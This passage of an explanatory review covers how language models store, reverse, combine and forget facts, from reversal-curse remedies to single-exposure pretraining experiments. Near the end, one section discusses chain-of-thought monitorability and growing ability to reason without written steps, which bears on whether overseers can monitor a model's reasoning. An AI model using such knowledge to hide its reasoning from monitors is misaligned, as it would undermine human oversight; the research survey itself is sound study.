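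The parts of the text that are reordered have to be the right size. If the program reverses every word, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and a model that has learned this cannot easily produce her name in the correct order. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on invented celebrities and compared two methods that avoid the problem. One reverses the word order but keeps each name intact. The other cuts the text at random into stretches of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the stretches.

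| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Also reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Also reversed, in random stretches | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The questions in both columns reverse the trained order. Keeping names intact helped the model recall names but not descriptions, which were still scrambled.

On Forger's biography, reverse training raised accuracy from 0% to about 99% when the question gave all six facts and asked for the full name, but accuracy stayed at zero when the question gave only a birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the facts, so the model associates the name with the whole set, much as it had associated her employer with the preceding text in forward training.

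The gains were smaller in a realistic pretraining run. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on the same amount of text, either all of it as written or half of it both as written and reversed. When asked for the celebrity child of a given parent, the ordinary model gave the right name at least once in ten attempts 3.9% of the time, and the best reverse-trained model did so 10.4% of the time. Both figures are low because the models were small, and the ordinary model also scored only 3.9% in the easier direction, from child to parent.

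In all these remedies, training includes examples in which the model must produce A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can sometimes learn the reverse without such examples. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 couples, made by pairing names at random. After training only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model could not name any husband's wife. The researchers then added statements that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". With these added, the model correctly answered about half of questions like "The wife of Bob is?".

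The effect is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, but 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. It also varied between 12% and 55% depending on a single training setting. The simpler statement that the name of Alice is Alice had no effect when used in place of the one about her husband's wife. So the training data need not contain reversed facts, but few documents contain the kind of statement that can substitute for them, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice.

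### A list of options can hide the curse or create a new failure

All the scores so far come from tests in which the model had to produce the answer itself. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on the invented celebrities and also gave them four options to choose from, so that guessing would score 25%. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights are typical:

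| Order in training | The question gives | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | the description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | the description | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | the name | 4.9% | 28.1% |

(For free answers, the figure is the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's response.)

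When the name came before the description in training, the model could hardly ever produce the name from the description, though it usually picked the right name from a list of four. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned that the name and the description belong together but cannot recall the fact backwards. However, the model may not need to recall anything backwards to answer these multiple-choice questions. It can recall what each listed person is known for, in the direction it was trained on, and compare the results with the question.

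When the description had come first, by contrast, the model answered well without options but did little better than guessing with them. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked several models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. In 70% to 100% of cases, the fact they wrote had a name as its subject, even when the question gave a description. Starting from the name works for facts learned with the name first, but when the description came first, the model can't recall it from the name. Asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", one Llama 2 model wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

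Training on description-first facts for 20 passes instead of 3 did not help, and neither did adding practice questions about other celebrities. A multiple-choice score can greatly overstate or understate how well a model would answer without a list of options.

### Two directions, two entries

When a remedy works, the model may have stored a single fact that it can recall in either direction, or it may have learned the reverse as a second fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for signs of each. Most facts in their training data appeared in both directions, to show that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only as "A > B", where they call A the source and B the target. In the test, the model had to supply A when given B.

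They compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of training that use masks, or blanks. The first is blank-filling with BERT. The second works with Gemma 3, a model that reads from left to right. Each training example gives the fact with a part blanked out, followed by the complete fact, and the model learns to predict the complete version. When the blank hides A, the model sees B first and then has to produce A, so the example puts the fact in reverse order without looking like a reversed sentence. At test time there were no masked copies in the prompt. (One of the data sets, simple reversal, used small models trained from scratch instead of BERT and Gemma.)

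| Data set | Filling in blanks | Next-token training with masked copies | Either method, source never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal: 1,000 made-up entities, 20 relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0% on all of them. BERT succeeded, although Allen-Zhu and Li had ruled out models of its type as a remedy because such models struggled with the biographies even in the forward direction. These statements are much shorter than the biographies.

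The last column is the most informative because it shows what happened when the researchers blanked out the relation and the target during training but never the source. The model still practiced filling in blanks with text on both sides, but it never had to predict A from B, and reverse accuracy fell to zero. Practice at predicting the source helps, and neither filling in other blanks nor reading in both directions can substitute for it. On the simple reversal data, every version of the masked-copy method that sometimes hid the source had some success, but the blank-filling models succeeded consistently only if training hid both the source and the target.

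Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the models' internal states just before the answer. If the two directions drew on a single stored fact, the state for "A > B" should be closer to the state for its reverse than to the states for unrelated facts. But the forward and reverse states stayed far apart under both methods. They also tested whether a model might apply a standard step that turns any fact into its reverse. If so, subtracting the reverse state from the forward state should give a recognizable result for any fact. They trained a linear probe to tell these differences from those between the states for two separate facts. For the masked-copy model, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. For the blank-filling model, it mostly failed to separate the reverse from other facts about the same source.

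The researchers conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. As they acknowledge, a linear probe would miss a more complicated link between the two states. The states also come just before different answers, B in one case and A in the other, which would make them less similar even if both answers came from one entry. And the two analyses give conflicting results about which method groups facts more strongly by source.

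The theory of Jeon and colleagues seems at first to point the other way. They study diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order and suffer less from the curse. Practice on "[blank] is B" teaches such a model to recover A when B is on the right, but a reverse question puts B on the left, so the training objective alone does not explain the improvement. In a one-layer model, the contribution that the word B makes to the score of the answer A is

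α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of where B appears in the sentence. The attention weight α measures how much the model attends to B, and it does depend on position. Training on sentences with B on the right raises Y(A, B), and the model can then use the same value to answer a question with B on the left. In the paper's experiments, one-layer diffusion models trained on facts in only one order answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions, while a comparable next-token model answered none.

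These models share the link from B to A between the two positions. The link from A to B is a different number, Y(B, A), and ordinary next-token training on "A is B" raises only that number. So the theory is compatible with two entries, and it explains how blank-filling creates the second. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with editing facts after training, where an edit made for one direction can fail to take effect when the question comes from the other.

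If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, it learns only one of them from a sentence in the Tarrow manual that goes from the blinking lamp to the slipped belt. It has to learn the other from a sentence that starts with the belt, elsewhere in the manual or on another page.

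## Classifying, comparing and combining stored facts

A model can give Anya Briar Forger's birth date correctly and still answer wrongly when asked whether she was born in an even month. In a companion paper to the biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li tested what models can do with facts they already recall well. They started with the models trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography. These models recalled nearly 100% of birth dates and 98% of majors correctly, so poor recall cannot explain most of the failures that follow.

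The simplest task was to give part of a fact. A model can learn to give Forger's full birth date, October 2, 1996, yet do badly when asked only for the year, because in training "1996" always came after the month and day.

The order of facts caused a similar problem when a question asked for two at once. If the biographies always named the employer before the work city, the model could give both in that order almost perfectly (for example, "Meta Platforms; Menlo Park"), but its accuracy dropped sharply when it had to give the city first. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies fixed this.

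### Even months and lucky majors

To test classification, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on the even-month question for up to 50,000 people and tested it on 50,000 others. In one version, all the training answers were a plain yes or no. In the other, about half of them named the month first, so that the answer for Forger read "October. Yes." They then tested the second model both ways:

| People in the training questions | Trained only on direct answers | Trained on both, answers directly | Trained on both, writes the month first |
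|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| 25,000 | 86.4% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the model scored 86% without the written step after 25,000 examples, so the paper overstates the result when it calls this a failure. But the model did learn slowly. A model that could use its stored birth months should need a few dozen examples at most to learn to sort twelve months into two groups.

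Writing "October" puts the month in context, and the model then only has to judge whether October is even. Nearly all the remaining errors come from writing the wrong month. With 10,000 people in the training questions, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, its accuracy would be

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%

which is close to the 94.2% it achieved.

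Practice with the written step added only 2 to 5 points when the model had to answer directly. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on plain questions about the same facts made little difference either.

The results were much worse for majors. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Communications, Forger's major, got 28, and Music got 99. The model had to learn these scores during fine-tuning. With 50,000 people in the training questions, it scored:

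| Question | Guessing | Answers directly | Writes the major first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the score of this person's major? | 1.0% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| What remainder does the score leave when divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model could usually give the score of 28 directly, but not the remainder of 3. Giving the score only requires replacing one label, "Communications", with another, "28", while giving the remainder requires putting 20 unrelated majors into the same group.

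Much more data helped with some of these tasks. A larger run used a bigger model and 5 million people, and its fine-tuning questions covered 2.5 million people. Accuracy on the yes-or-no comparison reached about 70%, but accuracy on the difference between two scores was still only 1.2%. The paper describes comparison among 100 options as barely better than guessing even at this size, but this is true only of the differences.

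Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on real people whose birth dates it could nearly always give. When it had to say directly which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950. For people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, while guessing would score 54.5%. The researchers suggest that the training data contained fewer examples for the narrower range. Dates within a single decade may also be harder to tell apart.

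The difficulty is specific to facts stored in the weights. GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in the prompt had an even sum without writing the sum down.

### Two facts from separate documents

In the Tarrow example, the question about unplugging the machine draws on three statements from the same manual. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can also combine facts from separate documents. They invented 693 chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two hops, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

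The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and GPT-4o, on the single facts, each worded 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step. The test used the other 243 chains. The models learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. Without that step, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the right city was no more probable than a city from another chain.

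One possible cause is where the model stores the facts. A model processes text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, so it has to find Hay in a lower layer than it looks up Hay's birthplace. If this were the only obstacle, about half the chains should work by chance. Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each chain into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed.

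The model had some success when both facts of a chain were in the same training document. The researchers suspect that it then learns a direct link from Russ to Showing, so it would not need to combine the two facts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) draws the same distinction mathematically. In its analysis, a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately cannot go directly from A to C, but it may learn to if one training sequence contains both.

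Llama could also combine an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues trained it on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It had learned only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so this is nearly a third of the score it could have achieved. A leaked document resembles this case more than the case of Russ and Hay, because it adds new facts to a model that has already learned a great deal. However, Llama had trained on the invented facts for several passes.

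### Why the second step fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training small models from scratch on facts made of symbols. Every fact appeared on its own in training, and some also appeared in two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had been the second step of another question in training.

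The researchers think the models failed at some types of two-hop question because their upper layers had too little training in looking up facts. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the link, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights, the models could answer all the types of two-hop question they had failed before.

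This may explain why Llama did better with Scala than with Hay. Pretraining text mentions real programming languages in many contexts, so the model has probably been trained to recall facts about Scala as a second step. Hay's birthplace appeared in its training only as a separate fact.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary language. They gave each of the 100,000 people in the synthetic biographies a friend and an enemy, so that a two-hop question could ask for the birthday of someone's friend. Some people also appeared in pretraining text that combined facts like these, while others had only their own biographies. For the second group, a model that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly got about 1% of two-hop questions right. The result was similar with all nine data formats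 the researchers tried and with a model six times as large.

Accuracy on two-hop questions left out of fine-tuning reached 76% for people who had appeared in combined text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned associations for particular people, not a general ability to combine facts. However, their largest model had only 774 million weights. They also leave open whether related facts that occur together in long, real documents could provide the same practice.

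A third study, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), attributes the failure to how the model stores the new fact. Shi taught altered facts about people to models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then asked two-hop questions that relied on those facts. For example, after teaching a model that someone is now a citizen of Japan, Shi asked it for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. With the original facts, they answered between 51% and 54% of the same questions correctly.

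In up to 56% of the errors, the model answered with the new fact itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. Shi argues that fine-tuning had taught the model to produce the word "Japan" but not to treat the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" as a reference to Japan. To test this, Shi replaced the model's internal state at that phrase with its state when reading the country's name. In one of the models, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how the model had learned the fact. The model could therefore often complete the second step once it had the link in a usable form.

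The studies disagree about which step causes the failure, but they also test different facts. In Shi's experiments, the second fact came from pretraining, while in those of Zhang and colleagues, the model had seen the second fact only on its own. A chain of two newly learned facts could fail for both reasons.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave others that hint at it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out the missing fact from such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and five places known only by labels such as "City 50337". One training example put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. No single example identifies the place, but together they show that it is Paris. They used only cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown place,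 so that the model could not just pick a near neighbor.

After one pass over 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each place, the model named the right city 56% of the time without any written steps. It could also pick out a typical food of the country from a list that included foods of neighboring countries, although the training data contained only distances.

In other tasks, models inferred simple functions from input-output pairs and estimated a coin's bias from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, so the model had to combine evidence from many examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with a later finding that models trained only on examples of a behavior can describe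 that behavior.

Here fine-tuning on the examples worked better than putting them in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for invented celebrities. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

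The difference between the tasks may explain why models succeeded here but failed on two-hop questions. Here, thousands of examples all point to the same hidden answer, whereas a two-hop question requires the model to join two specific facts. The model also already knew about Paris, including its distances from other cities, and only had to attach a new label to it. If a filter had removed a fact completely, the model would have no such knowledge to match the hints against. The coin and function tasks are closer to that situation, but their hidden information is only a number or a short formula.

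Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and think the models of the time were unlikely to show it in cases that matter for safety, because those cases would need much more complex inferences. They also note that real training data is full of irrelevant documents, though its greater variety might help.

### Reasoning with and without written steps

Most of these failures occur when a model has to answer immediately. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that modern reasoning models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, write a chain of thought before answering. Such a model can write down Forger's birth month or the name of Russ's spouse, then use it to work out the answer. Users may therefore never notice that the model cannot manipulate the fact directly. But the model still has to recall each fact before it can write it down.

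Models are also getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as a pretrained model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) falls, and with some changes to the architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

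In tests on real-world facts, Balesni and colleagues likewise found signs that the gap between answers with and without written steps may shrink in larger models. They caution that the models might have memorized some two-hop answers during pretraining. Even so, chance-level scores from 2023 and 2024 models are weak evidence about what a leading model can do without written steps in late 2026.

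## Fictional passages inserted into a pretraining run, once or ten times

In most of the experiments so far, models trained on each fact many times, but a document that a filter misses may appear in training only once, among trillions of other tokens. Chang and colleagues ran the closest public test of this case. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained models, inserted invented passages into the data, and measured the effect at every training step.

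The researchers used OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which had released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the exact order of the training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist. They inserted forty into the training data once, forty as ten unchanged copies and forty as ten paraphrases, with the repeats 100 steps apart. Each step trained the model on a batch of 2,048 sequences, or about 4 million tokens, and a passage filled only part of one sequence. After the last exposures, training continued on ordinary text for about 1,500 steps.

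### Three kinds of probe

In the passage about the government of Mars, Zorgon is prime minister and Calidus is his deputy. For each passage, the researchers made 15 cloze tests, which they call probes, five for each of their three levels of learning. Each probe's score is the probability the model assigns to the correct ending.

| Probe | Start of the statement, in brief | Correct ending |
|---|---|---|
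| Exact sentence | Mars, known for its centralized sub-planets, underwent political reform under ... | Zorgon's leadership |
| Reworded sentence | Mars saw its politics transformed during ... | Zorgon's leadership |
| Composed fact | Diplomacy with Jupiter's moons led to a formal agreement called ... | the Mars–Ganymede Pact |

Some of the composed facts barely require combining sentences. One is that the government sped up the transitional phase of Martian democracy, which a single sentence in the passage already states in a different order.

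### A small gain from each exposure

After the model trained on a passage, the correct endings became more probable on all three kinds of probe. The gain was largest for exact sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for composed facts. The gains took several steps to peak because the training program uses momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the following steps.

Chang and colleagues call the size of this gain effectivity. For a probe q and the i-th exposure to its passage,

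effectivity(q, i) = ℓ(q) at the peak after exposure i − ℓ(q) just before exposure i

Here ℓ(q) is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct ending. An increase of 0.3 makes the ending about 1.35 times as probable. An ending that started at one in 100,000 would still be very improbable after one such gain. Ten such gains with no forgetting in between would make it about 20 times as probable, or one in 5,000.

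The first exposure to a passage had a larger effect than later ones. Models with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than models with 1 billion, but more prior training did not help. Checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally from each exposure, even when the researchers gave all three the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). The researchers suggest that longer pretraining makes models more knowledgeable because they encounter more facts more often, without getting better at learning from each encounter.

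Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted new passages into resumed pretraining of Pythia, another family of open models. After 20 or 40 exposures, later checkpoints could recite more tokens in a row than earlier ones. This result and the OLMo result can both be right, because recitation depends on how probable the text was beforehand as well as on how much training adds, and a better model starts from a higher probability. The earliest Pythia checkpoint was also only 1,000 steps into training, much earlier than any of the OLMo checkpoints.

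### A worked example of forgetting

Once a passage stopped appearing, the gain began to fade. Retainability is the fraction of it that remains t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

retainability(q, t) = [ℓ(q) at t steps after the peak − ℓ(q) before the first exposure] / [ℓ(q) at the peak − ℓ(q) before the first exposure]

A value of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it has lost all of it. On average, retainability fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time. Between steps t₁ and t₂ it fell by about

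a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where a is the decay constant. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic.) For exact sentences and the middle checkpoint of the larger model, a was 0.25 after ten unchanged copies and 0.21 after ten paraphrases.

The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits its other figures. The researchers estimate that the gain from unchanged copies reaches zero when the logarithm of the number of later training tokens is 11.02. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. With a natural logarithm, it would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one step. Base 10 also gives a sensible starting point. A line that falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in time and reaches zero at 25,000 steps equals 1 between two and three steps after the peak.

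So the model loses 25 percentage points of the gain from unchanged copies each time the number of steps grows tenfold, and 21 points of the gain from paraphrases:

| Steps after the peak | Gain left, unchanged copies | Gain left, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 7% |
| 56,000 | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows are extrapolations, since the measurements stopped about 1,500 steps after the final exposure. The table also does not apply directly to a passage seen once, because the published decay constants cover only passages with ten exposures.

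Unchanged copies produced higher peaks than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe, but their gains faded faster, so the two ended up at similar levels. Gains on composed facts were the smallest and faded the most slowly, with decay constants of 0.20 for unchanged copies and 0.15 for paraphrases. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that studies still disagree about the effects of repetition.

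### The learnability threshold

If a fact appears again in training before the last gain has faded, the gains add up, and eventually the model may be able to state the fact. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances at which the gains still add up. Beyond it, each gain fades before the next one arrives, which they suggest is one reason models learn so little about obscure subjects, however long they train.

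The threshold is a hypothesis. The researchers always left 100 steps between exposures, so they did not test whether learning stops accumulating when exposures are further apart. They also caution that the real threshold may differ from the estimated zero points, for instance because other texts may support or contradict a fact. A page that appears only once in the training set has no second exposure to add to the first.

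Batch size affects how long a gain lasts. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, presumably because the passage made up more of the batch. But the estimated zero point for unchanged copies fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Much of this difference arises because a smaller batch means more steps for the same number of tokens. Counted in steps, the zero point fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Tokens are the more useful unit for a fact that appears at a steady rate in the data, and by that measure large batches make forgetting much slower. However, the small-batch runs also started with a fresh optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks recent adjustments, so the comparison is not entirely clean.

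### Real documents seen once

Two studies from 2026 isolate the effect of a single exposure more carefully. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They replaced 0.135% of the text, mostly with arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. They had paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The developers' own run, identical except for the replaced text, served as the control.

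Their main result covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. A single exposure raised the average log probability of the inserted document's tokens by 0.022 more than that of its partner's, making them about 2% more probable on average. The effect is very small but real, since the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

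The gain also faded. The researchers scored the documents every 1,000 steps, and the first measurement came an average of 495 steps after the exposure. On average, 68% of the gain measured then remained 1,000 to 2,000 steps after the exposure, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 steps, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The formula that Chang and colleagues fitted to unchanged copies predicts about 72%, 41% and 15% from the same starting point. The close match may be partly luck, because the two experiments differ in model size, batch size and learning rate, but it lends some support to extending the formula beyond 1,500 steps.

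Documents inserted early and late in this run had nearly the same final effect. The model had less time to forget the later ones, and those inserted after step 20,000 kept up to 82% of their gain, compared with at most 21% for those inserted in the first 4,000 steps. But the late documents had gained much less to begin with, because the learning rate was falling towards zero. With a different learning-rate schedule, timing could matter more.

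Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the developers' full post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained.

Much of the gain depended on the form of the text. In a smaller test, the researchers trained the model on papers extracted from their LaTeX source and then tested it on the same papers extracted from PDFs. The gain on the PDF text was about 35% of the gain on the LaTeX text, with a wide margin of error (10% to 53%).

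The model also improved on documents that the researchers had left out. The log probability of left-out arXiv papers rose by 0.042 per token compared with the original run, and inserting a paper raised its log probability by a further 0.023. Differences between the computers used for the two runs may account for some of the rise on left-out papers, but training on other papers probably explains much of it, since most of the inserted text came from arXiv. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole improvement on an inserted paper would have seemed to come from inserting it, when the insertion contributed only about a third.

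In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained much smaller models, with 124 million weights, and inserted a 194-token passage once, at step 200 of 9,536. They ran the experiment from eight random starting points. Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one, by 0.039 for a passage about an invented person and 0.044 for one about a real person. At the end of training, they found no difference for either passage. For the invented person, this is good evidence of forgetting, because the test would probably have detected a gain as large as the original one. For the real person, the final measurements were too noisy to reliably detect even a gain of that size.

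Both studies used models smaller than the 7-billion-weight OLMo, and Banaei and colleagues call for tests on larger ones. If larger models continue to have an advantage, a leading model could gain more from one exposure than any of these models did.

### From a higher probability to an answer

These experiments measure only the probability a model assigns to a text. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what their models would generate.

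To test recitation after a single exposure, Huang and colleagues inserted 256-token passages into the first batch of a resumed training run, then prompted the model with excerpts of up to 64 tokens. With a batch of 128 sequences, a model with 6.9 billion weights could recite at most about 12 tokens in a row on average. Larger batches made recitation shorter, and the original Pythia training used batches of 1,024 sequences. They conclude that models with fewer than 6.9 billion weights are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

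They also looked at texts that seemed to be very rare in the 6.9-billion-weight model's training data but that the model could still recite. Of these texts, 54% followed a standard template, and the prompt usually supplied the parts that varied. Others had near-copies elsewhere in the data, continued an obvious pattern such as a number sequence, or combined common phrases. The model could produce some of these texts before it trained on them.

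Answering questions also generally took more than one exposure. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models pretrained with 2,048 invented facts, each inserted in various wordings. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was at chance without any insertions and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of insertions. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used a program to adjust how often fictional passages appeared during pretraining, based on the probability the model assigned to the facts. Their model with about a billion weights stayed close to the intended probabilities but answered only 25% of the questions about the facts correctly, and smaller models did worse.

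A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about a fact while keeping some of the gain in probability. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned one fact and then ten others. After training on repeated statements, models failed every new question about the first fact in 54 cases, although the statement of that fact could still be more probable than before training. A small lasting rise in a document's probability is therefore weak evidence that the model can use its contents.

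### Memorizing documents about invented events

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) compared verbatim memorization with memorization of facts. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts and other documents. The researchers then continued training Llama and Gemma models on ordinary web text, with 5% of each batch drawn from the fictional material. They tested verbatim memorization by checking whether a model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly, and factual memorization by asking it questions about the events.

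Training on the fact sheets led to the fastest memorization but the smallest improvement on the questions, even though the sheets state the facts more plainly than the articles do. There were far fewer sheets than articles, so each sheet appeared more often in training and the wording varied less. The experiment does not separate the effects of layout, repetition and variety.

Even the improvement from articles owed little to learning particular facts. In one test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights trained on documents about two thirds of the events and then answered four-option questions about all of them:

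| Questions about | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

Training on documents about an event made a difference of only about half a percentage point. The model had apparently learned what correct answers in this fictional world tend to look like. This was easier because many of the wrong options did not fit the question. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered something. Without the second group of events, the model would have seemed to have learned the facts.

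### Learning and forgetting in Wikipedia

Invented facts make it easy to control what a model has seen, but they don't settle how a model learns from ordinary text. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on English Wikipedia after labeling the people, places and other entities mentioned in each passage. The labels also cover indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, so the researchers could look up every training step that included both the subject of a question and its answer.

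One study tested a model with a billion weights every 20,000 steps and counted a fact as learned if the model could answer at least one question about it. Between tests, the model learned some facts and forgot others. It both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those with only 1 to 10 such passages.

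This does not show that a single passage was enough. The count for each fact covered only the passages since the previous test, and the model may have seen others earlier. It could also have guessed some answers, such as a person's country from their name. And a passage that contains two names may not state how they are related.

Among models with 170 million to a billion weights, the larger ones were clearly more accurate only on frequent facts. Size made little difference when a fact's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than 100 passages. Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gained more probability from each exposure, but they compared models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and did not test whether the models could answer questions. So a larger model could gain more from a rare passage and still fail to answer a question about it.

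## Counting copies: the Hubble models

Chang and colleagues compared passages inserted once with passages inserted ten times, all within a short stretch of a longer run. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of copy numbers and spread the copies over entire pretraining runs. They trained each standard model on ordinary web text and paired it with a perturbed model trained on the same text with extra documents inserted. There are four pairs, one for each combination of model size (about 1 or 8 billion weights) and training length (100 or 500 billion tokens).

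The inserted documents included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs, and test questions with their answers. The researchers randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that stray copies would not distort the count. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

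The documents with zero copies serve as a control, like the left-out papers in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. Here too, training on some texts helped the models predict others of the same kind. The perturbed models predicted the left-out biographies better than the standard models did.

### Larger corpora, larger models and later copies

On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of a text when the same number of copies was spread through the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A text with 16 copies came up about every 3,000 steps with the smaller corpus and every 15,000 with the larger one, which gave the model more time to forget it between copies and after the last one.

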